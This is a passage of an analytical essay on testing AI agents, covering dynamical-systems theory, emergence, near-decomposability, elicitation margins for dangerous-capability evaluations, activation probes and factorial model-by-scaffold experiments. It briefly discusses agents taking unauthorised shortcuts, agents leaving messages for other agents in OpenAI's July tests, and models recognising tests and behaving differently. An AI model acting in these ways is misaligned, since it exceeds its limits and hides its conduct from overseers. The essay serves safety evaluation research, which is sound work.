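Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, modelled an agent and its environment as two coupled dynamical systems that are jointly responsible for the agent's behaviour. The account can be written as two equations:

*x*_A′ = *A*(*x*_A; *S*(*x*_E), *u*_A)

*x*_E′ = *E*(*x*_E; *M*(*x*_A), *u*_E)

Here *x*_A is the agent's state, *x*_E is the environment's state, and the primes mean rates of change. The rules *A* and *E* describe how these two states change. *S* turns the environment's state into the agent's sensory input, and *M* turns the agent's state into its effects on the environment. The terms *u*_A and *u*_E stand for other influences, such as a worn motor or the weather.

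In Beer's account, an agent fits its environment well if the trajectories of the coupled pair satisfy a given constraint. For example, the constraint might be that a robot's battery never runs flat. With the same rule *A*, the robot could succeed in a building with many charging points and fail in one with few.

In *Information and Dynamics in Brain-Body-Environment Systems*, Beer goes further, describing the whole brain-body-environment system as the proper unit for analysing the mechanisms of behaviour. This doesn't follow from the equations alone. The robot's success depends on both the robot and the building, but a researcher might still understand it best by studying each separately and then combining the results.

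### Two parts that are stable alone

The smallest useful example has one variable for each part:

*x*′ = −*x* + *ay*

*y*′ = −*y* + *bx*

The variables *x* and *y* measure how far each part is from rest, and *a* and *b* measure how strongly each part responds to the other. If a tester holds *y* at zero, *x* halves every 0.69 units of time, whatever its starting value. The same is true of *y* when *x* is held at zero, so each part returns to rest when tested alone.

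When the parts are connected, the pair changes at two rates, −1 + √(*ab*) and −1 − √(*ab*). The case where *a* and *b* are both 2 shows where these come from. Adding the two equations gives

(*x* + *y*)′ = −(*x* + *y*) + 2(*x* + *y*) = *x* + *y*

so the sum grows at a rate of +1, which makes it about 150 times as large after five units of time. Subtracting them shows that the difference between *x* and *y* shrinks at a rate of −3. Almost any starting point therefore leads to growth without limit, the exception being one where *x* and *y* cancel exactly.

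| *a* | *b* | Rates | What the connected pair does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.01 | −0.99 and −1.01 | Settles almost as each part would alone |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 and −1.5 | Settles, but more slowly |
| 2 | 2 | +1 and −3 | Grows without limit |
| 4 | 0.2 | −0.11 and −1.89 | Settles very slowly |
| 4 | 0.3 | +0.10 and −2.10 | Grows slowly |
| 2 | −2 | −1 ± 2*i* | Swings back and forth while settling |

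In the last row, the responses have opposite signs, so a rise in one part changes the other in a way that brings the first back down, as in Watt's governor. When both responses are positive, the pair grows if *ab* is greater than 1. With *a* at 4, the pair settles when *b* is 0.2 but grows when *b* is 0.3. Mathematicians call this change in behaviour a bifurcation. In a real system, something would eventually run out or break, so the equations predict that the pair will leave its resting state but not where it will end up.

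Tests of *x* with its input held at zero miss the growth completely. Tests with other fixed inputs don't reveal it directly either, because *x* settles in every one. For example, when *a* is 2, *x* settles at 2 if the tester holds *y* at 1, and at 20 if the tester holds *y* at 10.

But those results also show that *x* settles at twice its input. If the tester finds the same for *y*, a disturbance that goes round the loop comes back four times as large, so the tester can predict growth without connecting the parts. Control engineers routinely make such predictions. They usually also measure how quickly each part responds, because a delay can make even a correcting loop unstable, as when someone keeps adjusting a shower that is slow to warm up.

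The example is therefore a good argument against judging a part only by whether it behaves acceptably when its inputs are fixed, but it does not show that analysis by parts must fail. Someone who had measured only *x* could still conclude that *x* will settle with any partner whose response *b* is positive and below 0.5. They would not know whether the actual partner meets that condition.

### An agent run as an iterated map

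An AI agent acts in steps, so its run is easier to describe with an iterated map, a rule that turns the current state into the next one and is then applied to the result. Let *c*ₜ be the record in the model's input at step *t*, *z*ₜ the model's output, *e*ₜ the state of the environment and *o*ₜ what the agent observes. Then:

*z*ₜ ~ *m*(*c*ₜ)

(*e*ₜ₊₁, *o*ₜ₊₁) = *E*(*e*ₜ, *z*ₜ)

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *U*(*c*ₜ, *z*ₜ, *o*ₜ₊₁)

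In the first line, the scaffold draws an output from the probabilities the model *m* assigns. In the second, the environment changes and returns an observation. In the third, the scaffold uses its own rule *U* to update the record, which becomes the model's next input. Anything that lasts from one step to the next is in the record or the environment.

Even generating a single answer involves iterating a map, since each token becomes part of the input for the next. A model-only evaluation includes that inner loop but leaves out the second equation, so nothing the model writes can change what it later observes.

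A fixed question set tests *m* on prewritten records, but the records in an agent's run depend on all three equations. If each step could go in ten noticeably different directions, ten steps could produce ten billion different records, and 1,000 questions would match at most one in ten million of them. The questions could still be useful, because a model may treat similar records alike. The more serious problem is that an agent's records may differ systematically from the questions, since they contain the model's own earlier choices, mistakes and results.

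Suppose an agent takes an unauthorised shortcut in 1% of steps when its previous step was clean, but in 90% of steps when its previous step was itself a shortcut. A question set that contains only clean records would measure 1%. In a long run, the share of steps that are shortcuts, π, approaches a value that satisfies

π = 0.01(1 − π) + 0.90π

which gives 0.01/0.11, or about 9%. A short run could miss this too. The chance that the first ten steps are all clean is 90%, but the chance that the first 200 are is only 13%.

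A tester who included some records with a shortcut would measure both the 1% and the 90%, and could calculate the 9% without a long run. These figures are invented, and a real model could respond to anything in its record, not just the last step. The hard part is knowing which records to write, as it would have been with the message board in OpenAI's July tests.

### When only a simulation will do

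In the shortcut example, a formula gives the answer without running the agent, but some systems may have no such formula. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) calls a large-scale state of a system weakly emergent if it can be derived from the system's external conditions and the rules for its parts, but only by simulation. External conditions include the starting state, later inputs and any chance events.

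Bedau's main example is the Game of Life, played on a grid of cells that are either living or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives only if it has two or three living neighbours. Some patterns are easy to predict. A five-cell pattern called a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, forever. Another five-cell pattern, the R pentomino, grows irregularly and throws off gliders. Bedau knew of no way to find out whether it would grow forever except to run it. It settles after 1,103 steps, apart from the gliders, which keep moving.

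In strong emergence, by contrast, the whole has causal powers that don't come from the activity of its parts. Bedau calls this idea "uncomfortably like magic" and finds little evidence that it is useful to scientists.

Weak emergence is a reason to simulate the whole system, but the simulation needs only the rules for the parts and the external conditions. A summary of the parts, such as a test score, is not enough. Simulating an AI agent means running the model in its scaffold with a copy of the environment. A tester can copy a folder of files exactly, but can only imitate a person who might object to the agent's work.

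Bedau meant his definition to describe systems themselves, not the limits of human knowledge. In his view, even a perfect calculator would have to go through all the steps. *Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports that some philosophers object that the definition can only be about what we are able to work out. *Varieties of Emergence* instead defines something as weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the lower level.

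The growth of *x* and *y* isn't weakly emergent in Bedau's sense, because a formula gives their values at any future time. It might count as emergent under the other definition for somebody who expected two stable parts to form a stable pair. A tester doesn't need to choose between the definitions, because under either one the whole system needs testing if nobody can yet predict a run from the parts.

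### When the parts are nearly independent

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) gave a general reason why analysis by parts often works. He defined a nearly decomposable system as one in which interactions between the parts are weak compared with those inside them, but not negligible. Each part of such a system behaves almost independently of the others in the short run, and depends on them only in an aggregate way in the long run.

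His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. He supposes that heat flows between neighbouring cubicles at a rate of 100 per degree of difference if they are in the same room, and 1 or 2 if they are in different rooms. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, the temperature evens out within each room in hours, but across the whole building in days. After the first few hours, one thermometer per room is enough to describe the temperatures in the building.

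The pair with *a* and *b* at 0.01 is also nearly decomposable, and tests of each part alone would predict its behavior very well. At 0.5, they would correctly predict that the pair settles but would overestimate how fast. At 2, they would get even the direction of change wrong. So the case for studying a system as a whole depends on how strongly its parts are linked, not just on whether they are.

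Simon thought that most complex systems in nature were nearly decomposable, because complex things form much faster from stable sub-assemblies than from individual pieces. A later commentary, also called *The architecture of complexity*, points out that real systems have connections that cut across their hierarchy, and that Simon hoped these would matter less. Simon himself mentioned one exception, the economy, where most industries interact strongly with only a few others but consumption has strong links to nearly all of them.

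A model and its scaffold can be strongly linked even though they are easy to separate. Much less information passes between them than within the model, but one line of text from a tool can change everything the model does afterwards. Agents working separately on unrelated tasks are much more like the rooms in Simon's building, as long as they aren't linked by something like the shared package server in OpenAI's July tests.

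Simon's building also helps explain why long runs can differ from short ones. A tester could ignore the heat passing between rooms over an hour, but over a week that heat determines the temperature of every room. In the shortcut example, a 1% chance per step affects few ten-step runs but most 200-step runs.

Simon wrote that someone could be both a reductionist in principle and a "pragmatic holist", because it is often hard to infer the properties of a whole from its parts. This is a sensible position for someone testing AI models.

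### Objections to dynamical theories of mind

One objection is that the governor is too simple to teach us much about thinking. It always returns to the same speed, and nothing in its state distinguishes a heavier load from a weaker fire. In *Embodied Cognition as Analog Computation*, Isaac argues that researchers have relied too much on intuitions about such devices, and suggests comparing minds instead to analog computers such as the MONIAC, which calculates with flowing water.

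Dynamicists can reply that they have studied more capable systems. Beer and colleagues evolved simulated agents that had to open their mouths for edible food and keep them closed for inedible food. A smell indicated which kind was coming, but the smells swapped meanings at unpredictable times. Agents with only three artificial neurons learned the rule and relearned it after each swap.

The experiment counters the complaint about simplicity but weakens the contrast between dynamics and computation. The researchers were able to summarise the agent's normal behaviour as a finite-state machine, one of the simplest models of a computer, which moves between a few distinct states by fixed rules. A system can therefore be described in both ways, and evidence for one description isn't necessarily evidence against the other.

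Dynamicists do study parts in practice, though other critics have asked whether dynamical accounts can explain anything by its parts, since each part is always responding to the others. *The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception* analyses a simulated agent that evolved to catch circles and avoid diamonds. It starts with the entire coupled system, then examines the interaction between agent and environment, and finally the agent's neurons. In related work, Beer and a colleague calculated where an agent's state would settle if its sensory input stayed fixed. This was a step in analysing the whole system, and they used the results to explain the agent's path as the input changed.

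A third criticism is that almost anything that changes is a dynamical system, so calling the mind one conveys very little. Van Gelder tried to narrow the idea by requiring that distances between states, or amounts of time, systematically affect how the system behaves. Beer largely accepts the criticism. In *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, he writes that the mathematical idea alone is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything, and he proposes a more specific framework.

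A specific dynamical model can make predictions that turn out to be wrong. *The dynamics of perception and action* (2006) describes stable ways of doing a task as attractors, states that an agent avoids as repellers, and switches from one behaviour to another as bifurcations. Saying only that an AI agent is a dynamical system is not very informative. To make a claim comparable to those in the paper, a researcher would have to name the variables and measure how they change. For example, a researcher could test whether an agent becomes more likely to take shortcuts once its record contains one.

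### "Bounded Alignment" and AI agents

In *Bounded Alignment*, Minai (2025) applies these ideas to AI, mainly to future agents with general intelligence. Minai argues that such an agent and its environment would both be complex dynamical systems and that the agent's behaviour would emerge from their interaction. Nobody could anticipate every situation the agent might meet. Its values would also be emergent and could change as it learned.

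Minai therefore thinks developers should aim for bounded alignment, meaning that an agent's behaviour is almost always acceptable to almost everyone who deals with it or is affected by it. The name is an analogy with bounded rationality, another of Simon's ideas, which concerns decisions made with limited knowledge and time.

The paper also describes a conflict between safety attributes, such as obedience, honesty and transparency, and performance attributes, such as autonomy, creativity and lifelong learning. In Minai's view, even a robot waiter would need all the performance attributes, because people couldn't tell it in advance what to do in every situation. But the same attributes would allow it to deceive or disobey, and continued learning could erase its initial good behaviour. Minai concludes that, unlike with computers and aircraft, factory settings and tests would not guarantee how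 such agents behave later.

This is a position paper without experiments, and its conclusion about tests needs more than the premise that agents and environments are dynamical systems. For example, the pair *x* and *y* is a dynamical system, but two measurements are enough to predict its behavior. The difficulty must come from Minai's other assumptions, that the environment is open and complex and that the agent never stops learning. The assumption about learning doesn't fit agents whose weights are fixed, since an operator can delete their saved notes and start again with the original model. Minai also calls current language models passive and distinguishes them from future agents.

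A test can be useful without providing a guarantee, but Minai gives no way to estimate how much a good result should reassure us. The definition of bounded alignment also doesn't say how often "almost always" is. If an agent took a million actions a day and 99.99% of them were acceptable, it would still take 100 unacceptable actions every day.

The conflict between safety and performance is plausible, but it mostly concerns what an agent could do, not how likely it is to do it. OpenAI's difficulty in making GPT-6.1 Astra both persistent and respectful of its limits fits Minai's account, though one model can't show that the conflict is unavoidable.

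Minai's more specific criticism of value tests is stronger. Researchers can question a model to find out what it values, but they will probably miss values they didn't think to ask about. The same problem affects tests of agents, because somebody has to choose the scenarios. If an agent kept learning in a changing world, last month's test of the whole system could also be as out of date as last month's test of the model.

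## What can a test of the model alone establish?

The results of testing a whole system apply to that particular system, and scaffolds change far more often than weights. A company may update its coding product every week around the same model, while thousands of customers connect that model to software its developer never sees. Nobody can test all of these combinations in advance, so a tester might reasonably start with the model, which they all share.

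### The case for testing the model alone

The case against relying on a test of the model alone is strongest when a developer is deciding whether to publish the model's weights. If the developer only sells access through its own servers, it can watch for misuse and close accounts when somebody finds a dangerous scaffold. It can't recall published weights, so anyone with a copy can add a scaffold invented two years later. Building better scaffolds also doesn't require a large laboratory. In *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, Davidson and colleagues put the computing cost of training GPT-4 at around $50 million, but found that improving a trained model by fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as its original training. Some of the prompts and scaffolds they studied needed no further training.

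A fixed test also makes models easier to compare. If two models answer the same questions with the same prompt, sampling method and length limit, the difference in their scores comes from the weights, although the prompt may suit one model better than the other. The tester can also repeat the test next year, because it doesn't depend on websites that may change.

Testing a model alone also costs little because it uses few tokens. A thousand 200-token questions with 500-token answers come to 700,000 tokens, about a quarter of what the 50-call agent run described earlier used on one task. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) combined results for about 5,000 models with new tests of more than 2,000 others, on six benchmarks. By comparison, testing agents built from just nine models for the Holistic Agent Leaderboard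 cost about $40,000.

The safety chapter of the European Union's code for general-purpose AI, *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), applies to providers of models with systemic risk, not to AI systems. A rule about models can still require tests of more than the model alone. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), an appendix to the code requires elicitation that matches what likely misusers could do, for example with scaffolding, tools and fine-tuning.

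### Success and failure are not equally informative

A model-only test can establish that a capability is present, but a failure shows only that the conditions of the test didn't bring it out. A tester needs just one working system to show that some system built on the model can do a task, but would have to rule out every permitted scaffold to show that none can. OpenAI's safety framework, as *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes it, treats any one-time elicitation as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling", even when the testers used the best scaffolds available.

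A success shows that a model has a capability only if it is genuine. Asking enough questions will rule out lucky guesses, but leaked answers are harder to exclude. A model may also fail in a poor scaffold at something it can do alone, so a good score doesn't guarantee a good product. Neither problem does much to weaken a result such as Opus 5's full marks at the 2026 Mathematical Olympiad, because the problems were new and the aim was to find out what the model could do.

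A model can fail a test for trivial reasons. *AI4AI at Test-Time* (2026) had stronger models write scaffolds for weaker ones and classified the techniques in the final scaffolds from 72 runs. Among those written for GPT-5.4-mini, nearly all made sure that software could read the chosen answer, nearly all set the model to always pick the most probable token, and many required written reasoning. A tester can easily add these measures to a model-only test, and should do so before drawing strong conclusions from a low score.

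Other failures have deeper causes. *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations* (2026) tested whether a student model could learn to match a scaffolded teacher without using the scaffold. Students of the same size as their teachers always fell short, but the gap narrowed or closed with larger students, longer reasoning or simpler scaffolds.

The paper also offers a mathematical explanation. One class of problems, called NL, includes finding out whether a route exists between two points in a network of one-way streets. Most specialists believe, though nobody has proved, that NL contains problems outside a more limited class called TC⁰. If they are right, a scaffold that carries out a search can solve problems that no model of the kind the paper studied can solve with only brief reasoning. The result concerns problems that can grow without limit, so it doesn't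 predict failure on a map of 20 streets. But it does mean that a brief answer can fail for reasons unrelated to how much the model knows.

### When a failure still tells us something

Suppose a company has measured the melting point of a new compound and never published it. A model that was never given the number can't supply it. Adding a planner, a rater or 50 more attempts won't help, because they all use the same weights. If the permitted tools can't look up, measure or calculate the number, a scaffold can't supply it either. The tester should still ask in several ways, in case the model learned the answer but refused or misinterpreted the question.

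The condition about tools is essential. Davidson and colleagues describe Toolformer, a small model fine-tuned to use tools including a calculator, a search engine and a question-answering system. It beat a model trained with about 20 times as much compute on tests of factual knowledge. A failure to recall those facts without tools would have been weak evidence of how well it could answer with them.

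Zhang and colleagues found a related difference between knowledge and reasoning. They compared models that had received only their initial training with the best results from models that had received further training. The first group was already close to the best results on MMLU-Pro, which relies heavily on knowledge, but far below them on hard mathematics and on following instructions. This suggests that failing a knowledge test is usually more informative than failing a mathematics test. The evidence is indirect, however, because further training, unlike a scaffold, changes the model's weights.

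### Adding a margin

An evaluator can still use a low score to rule out a capability by allowing for better scaffolds. If *L* is the measured score, *M* the allowance and *T* the score at which the capability would become a concern, the evaluator rules it out when

*L* + *M* < *T*

Suppose a model scores 40 on a test of hacking skill and the threshold is 75. With a margin of 28 points, the evaluator assumes that a better scaffold could raise the score to 68, which is below the threshold. With a margin of 37 points, the assumed score is 77, and the evaluator can't rule the capability out. The measured score is the same in both cases, but the conclusion changes once the margin reaches 35 points.

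Some evaluators make the test easier to pass instead of adding points. Davidson and colleagues report that in 2023 Anthropic counted a task as passed even if the model succeeded only 10% of the time, and treated a capability threshold as reached if the model passed half the tasks.

The margin has to last until the next test. METR (2024) suggests that it should cover improvements by the developer during that time and by reckless or malicious outsiders, especially if they have stolen the weights. For published weights, there may be no later test that could lead to a recall.

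A margin also has to cover anything missing from the original test. The older forum post *Model evals for dangerous capabilities* quotes Anthropic's admission that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques such as written reasoning or picking the best of several attempts. Anthropic still believed its elicitation gap was small. That belief would have been easier to support if Anthropic had added the techniques and rerun the tests.

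### Why the largest known gap is not a ceiling

The obvious choice for *M* is the largest gap anyone has measured. Twenty-eight points, for example, was the widest spread between scaffolds in Starace's experiment. But the next scaffold may do better than all the earlier ones. If someone has measured *n* gaps and *m* more will follow from the same distribution, with no ties, each of the *n* + *m* gaps is equally likely to be the largest. The chance that a future one sets the record is therefore

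*m* / (*n* + *m*)

After nine measurements, the next scaffold has a 10% chance of beating the best result so far, and the chance that at least one of the next 20 will beat it is about 69%. These figures are probably too low, because engineers learn from earlier scaffolds, so future ones should tend to be better.

The gap on one test is also a poor guide to the gap on another. Tools added half a point to Opus 5's score on ArxivMath and 53 points on Chartography. The starting score also limits the gain, because a model that scores 90% can gain at most 10 points. An evaluator could avoid predicting scores above 100% by applying the change in the odds of success instead of the change in points. A rise from 40% to 68% multiplies the odds by about 3.2, and the same factor would raise a score of 10% to 26%, or a score of 60% to 83%. But there is no reason to expect a scaffold to multiply the odds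 equally on a chart-reading test and a hacking test.

### The compute-equivalent gain

Davidson and colleagues proposed a common unit in 2023 for comparing improvements across tests. They asked how much more training compute a model would need to do as well without an improvement as it does with it. Suppose a model trained with compute *C* scores 50%, and a new prompt raises this to 60%. If a similar model would need compute *C*′ to reach 60% with the old prompt, then

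compute-equivalent gain = *C*′ / *C*

They took their figures from published papers and ran no experiments of their own. The table gives five of their estimates.

| Technique | Test | Compute-equivalent gain | Compute per answer, compared with before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved examples in the prompt | SuperGLUE, a set of language tasks | More than 26 | 5 to 50 times |
| Step-by-step reasoning | Several benchmarks | More than 9 | 10 times |
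| Fine-tuning to use a web browser | Long-form questions | More than 13 | Unchanged |
| A trained verifier that picks from 100 answers | School mathematics | More than 26 | 200 times |
| LATS, an agent that searches through possible actions | Short programming problems | More than 10 | About 80 times |

Most of the gains the researchers estimated were above 5, but these estimates are now mainly of historical interest because they come from models such as GPT-3 and PaLM. Even in 2023, the researchers found smaller gains from step-by-step reasoning when they used data from newer models.

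To turn such a gain into a margin, an evaluator also needs to know how scores rise with training compute. If a tenfold increase adds 10 points, a gain of 5 adds 7 points and a gain of 20 adds 13. If these two gains multiplied, the combined gain of 100 would add 20 points, raising the invented model from 40 to 60. If a tenfold increase instead adds 20 points, the same gain of 100 takes the model to 80, above the threshold. Davidson and colleagues suspect that gains don't simply multiply and that each improvement adds less than the one before, but they had too little data to check.

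The unit becomes unreliable when extra training barely improves the score. One of their calculations gave a gain of 1.2 million for a combination of fine-tuning and majority voting on mathematics problems. They regarded some of these estimates as implausibly high. The estimates were probably so high because matching a moderate increase in the score would have required a very large increase in compute.

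This problem is most extreme for agents. A model without a browser can't book a flight no matter how long it trains, so no value of *C*′ exists. Davidson and colleagues therefore gave no estimate for many scaffolds and suggested comparing one agent design with another instead. The method is least useful for the tasks where a model-only test is likely to miss the most.

### Later estimates

Epoch AI's 2025 *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* applied the same unit to models trained to reason at length before answering. It estimated that OpenAI's o1 had a gain of about 9 over GPT-4o on a set of difficult science questions. Across the models and tests it examined, gains ranged from about 1 to 100, with a central estimate of 10. Data from Anthropic's models suggested that reasoning training and longer thinking contributed about equally.

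Epoch AI calls these estimates highly uncertain. It had few data points and had to assume that Claude 3.7 Sonnet was essentially Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training. The gain also varied by task. Reasoning made almost no difference on GeoBench, in which a model guesses where someone took a photo. MIRI's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* has since used the tenfold figure to discuss policy, noting that it applies to certain benchmarks.

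*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) reports Anthropic's informal estimate that improvements after training multiply efficiency by 3 each year. At that rate, the gain would be a factor of 27 after three years and 81 after four. If a tenfold increase in compute adds 20 points, the invented model would rise from 40 to 69 in three years and to 78 in four. An evaluator could rule out the capability for a model due for another test next year, but not for one whose weights will stay in circulation indefinitely. The calculation is no more reliable than the informal estimate behind it. In *Forecasting future gains due to post-training enhancements*, Eli and Joel tried to develop such forecasts for risk assessments and acknowledged that they relied on a lot of guesswork.

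Zhang and colleagues took a more empirical approach. For each level of training compute, they estimated the score that 98% of models with further training don't exceed, using the curve

*q*(*z*) = *y*₀ + *L* · σ(*a* + β*z*)

where *z* is the logarithm of the compute, *y*₀ is the lowest score on the curve and *L* is the most that extra compute can add. At 10²⁴ operations, the estimate was 54% for hard mathematics and 83% for following instructions. An evaluator could use the distance between a new model's score and this curve as a margin, which would reflect thousands of attempts to improve models instead of a single gap.

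Zhang and colleagues also checked whether curves fitted to older models still held for newer ones. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the curve stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. In mathematics, newer models exceeded the old curve too often, so a margin based on it would have been too small. They warn that a new training method could push scores above any of their curves. Their data come from benchmarks on which models mostly answer questions directly, so the curves don't show how much an agent scaffold would add.

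### Looking inside the model

Margins deal with capabilities, but a tester may also want to know about a propensity that no question reveals. The model may recognise the test and answer differently, or the tester may not know what to ask. Training can leave such a propensity in the weights, as may have happened with the habit, seen at OpenAI, of leaving messages for other agents. Someone with access to the weights could, in principle, look for it there.

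When a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A simple way to study them is to train a probe, a small program that calculates

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*)

where *h* is the list of activations, and the tester fits the weights *w* and the constant *b* to labelled examples. The examples might be records of agents that went on to break a rule and records of agents that didn't. If the probe also works on new records, the activations contain information that predicts rule-breaking.

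However, the network may not use that information. If most of the rule-breaking happened in hacking tasks, the probe may only be detecting that the task involves hacking. A stronger test is to change the activations and observe what the network does, as researchers did with the Othello network. A similar result for rule-breaking would be good evidence that the tester had found part of its cause, at least for the records in the experiment.

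Testers who use probes still need to choose good inputs. Activations arise only when the network processes a text, so a tester who never thinks to include a message board may never see what the model does with one. A probe must also be trained on examples of the conduct, so it is better at finding known problems than at discovering new ones.

A probe's alarms are less reliable when the conduct it detects is rare. Suppose one record in 1,000 leads to rule-breaking, and a probe detects 95% of those cases but also flags 1% of harmless records. Out of 100,000 records, it would flag 95 real cases and 999 harmless ones, so fewer than 9% of its alarms would be correct. A tester could use the probe to choose which records to read, but couldn't conclude from one alarm that an agent was about to break a rule.

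A probe that finds nothing doesn't prove that the tendency is absent, because the network may represent it in a way the probe can't detect. Van Duijn and colleagues found little evidence about the internals of agents, so inspection can provide useful leads but can't show that a large model is safe in scaffolds nobody has tried. Even a tester who had correctly identified a tendency in the weights would not know how often an agent acted on it, since that can depend heavily on the scaffold and prompt, as OpenAI's experiment after the July attack suggested.

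## How can a system be tested when its scaffold will change?

Before a new scaffold exists, testers can run the model in several existing ones and measure how much the results vary. If changing the scaffold usually moves scores by a small or predictable amount, old results are a reasonable guide to how the product will perform with a new scaffold. Otherwise, the product needs a new test.

### Crossing models with scaffolds

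A factorial experiment runs every model in every scaffold. Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026), in *MedicalHarness*, write each score in such an experiment as a sum:

score = μ + α + β + γ + ε

Here μ is the average over all models and scaffolds, α is how far the model's average lies above or below μ, and β is the same for the scaffold. The interaction, γ, is how much better or worse the model does in that scaffold than α and β predict. The last term, ε, is the variation between repeated runs.

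Four scores from a larger experiment show how the calculation works. Koc, Washikar and colleagues (2026), in *ShellBench*, gave agents everyday tasks, such as choosing a restaurant from conflicting emails and saved web pages. Two of their models scored as follows in two of their scaffolds:

| | Pi | Claude Code | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.3% | 55.4% | 60.35% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 61.0% | 63.0% | 62.00% |
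| Average | 63.15% | 59.20% | 61.18% |

Astra's average is 0.83 points below the overall average, and Pi's is 1.98 above it. If these effects simply added, with no interaction, Astra would score about 62.3% in Pi. It scored 65.3%, so the interaction is 3 points. The model accounts for 5% of the variation, the scaffold for 29% and the interaction for 66%, in proportion to the squares of their effects. Astra leads by 4.3 points in Pi but trails by 7.6 in Claude Code, so neither model is better in both scaffolds.

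These four scores are an extreme case. The full experiment covered 12 models, five scaffolds and three levels of reasoning effort, with 100 tasks and 53,100 runs. Among the 11 models that ran in all five scaffolds, the model accounted for 95.7% of the variation, the scaffold for 0.4% and the interaction for 4.0%, which includes noise. These models' average scores ranged from 19% to 62%, so the choice of model was bound to matter a lot. Among the five best models, the model's share fell to 65.6% and the scaffold's rose to 16.5%, which leaves about 18% for the interaction. The shares apply to the particular models and scaffolds compared, so those for the best five are more relevant to someone choosing between two leading models.

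Koc and colleagues' grading also affected the comparison. In the restaurant task, agents chose the right venue in 522 of 531 attempts, but 331 failed only because the agent didn't name all the files it had relied on. With GPT-6.1 Sol, that happened in eight of nine attempts in Codex and one of nine in OpenClaw. When the researchers rescored all the tasks without the requirements about sources and outdated information, Codex moved from fourth place to first. Several of the researchers maintain OpenClaw, which had led the original ranking by a hundredth of a point.

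### Separating scaffolds from noise

Wang and colleagues ran five open-weight models in five scaffolds on 107 medical tasks, three times each. Averaged over four task types, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between model and scaffold for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the scaffold and the interaction together accounted for 40%. On work with clinical data, where agents rarely succeeded, differences between repeated runs accounted for 40%.

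Comparing scaffolds requires repeated runs. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) criticises studies that compare them without measuring run-to-run variation. One example it gives is Agents' Last Exam, where one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five scaffolds, while twelve models' scores spanned 16.8 points in one scaffold. In ShellBench, the typical standard deviation between attempts was 2 points. With that much noise, if five identical scaffolds were each run once, the best would beat the worst by about 4.7 points on average. Averaging three runs of each would reduce the gap to about 2.7 points. Agents' Last Exam may be more or less noisy than ShellBench, but much of its 4.9-point spread could easily be due to chance.

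*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) also found that models matter more than scaffolds. Across several benchmarks, the gap between the best and worst of eight models was 5.2 times the gap between the best and worst of four scaffolds. But its regression had no interaction term, so it can't show whether the models would keep their order if the scaffold changed. *When Agents Fail* (2026) reports that changing the scaffold can reverse the order within a benchmark. The two findings are compatible, because models with similar scores can change places even when the average difference between strong and weak models is large.

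An experiment with several benchmarks also needs scaffolds that run on more than one of them. Otherwise, nobody can tell whether a scaffold is good in general or just suits its benchmark. Hardy and colleagues could separate these effects in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard's data because one scaffold had run on eight benchmarks and another linked the ninth to the rest. The distinction also matters for safety scores, where Gringras found that the interaction between scaffold and benchmark was about three times as large as the scaffold's own effect.

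### Skills and memory

Users often change part of a scaffold without replacing the whole. For example, they may install a skill, which is a folder containing instructions and sometimes programs for one kind of work. The scaffold shows the model a short description of each skill, and the model loads the ones it selects.

*SkillsBench* (2026) found that skills raised the average pass rate on 87 tasks from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and scaffold. But each task came with suitable skills already picked out, while a working agent has to find them in whatever library its user has installed. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) designed a factorial experiment to measure how that search affects performance. They plan to run 11 models in four scaffolds (Claude Code, Codex, OpenCode and Ginkley) under three conditions, each with memory off and on: no skill, hand-picked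 skills, and a library from which the agent must choose.

Dong and colleagues published the experiment's design in November 2026, before it had results, so the figures in this example are invented. If an agent scored 40% without skills, 60% with hand-picked skills and 50% with the library, the contents of the skills would add 20 points, and the agent would lose half of that gain by failing to find or choose the right skill.

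It has only four tasks so far, two in materials science and two in biology. One asks the agent to identify a crystal from an X-ray pattern, for instance. With three attempts at each task, a model needs

4 scaffolds × 3 skill conditions × 2 memory modes × 4 tasks × 3 attempts = 288 runs

and 11 models need 3,168. Dong and colleagues will estimate their uncertainty by resampling the tasks 10,000 times, but four tasks can produce only 35 different samples. The first results will therefore say little about other kinds of work, although the team intends to add tasks.

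Two features of the design would be useful elsewhere. When memory is off, every run starts with a new session, folder and memory store, so a second attempt can't learn from the first. The runs in AISI's July tests weren't independent in this way. All four scaffolds also offer the same tools, which avoids the main problem with comparing ReAct to the other scaffolds in Starace's experiment. But Dong and colleagues switch off any tool that only one scaffold has, so their results won't show how the complete products perform. One of the researchers works for BraneMatrix, which develops Ginkley.

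### The cost of testing every combination

Testing a model with every combination of five scaffolds, three memory settings and four sets of tools would require 60 configurations. With 100 tasks and three attempts at each, that is 18,000 runs per model. At the average costs that Koc and colleagues estimated for ShellBench, those runs would cost about $3,400 for GPT-6.1 Sol and $19,800 for GPT-6 Astra, before grading. Their agents typically finished in one to three minutes, and tasks that take hours would cost far more. Adding three permission modes and a choice between one agent and ten would raise the total to 108,000 runs per model.

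The tester could avoid most of this testing if each part of the system added a fixed number of points, whatever the other parts were. The tester would then need to estimate only ten numbers: a starting score, four differences between scaffolds, two between memory settings and three between tool sets. Ten well-chosen configurations would be enough, requiring 3,000 runs per model. If every pair of parts could also interact, the minimum would rise to 36 configurations and 10,800 runs per model.

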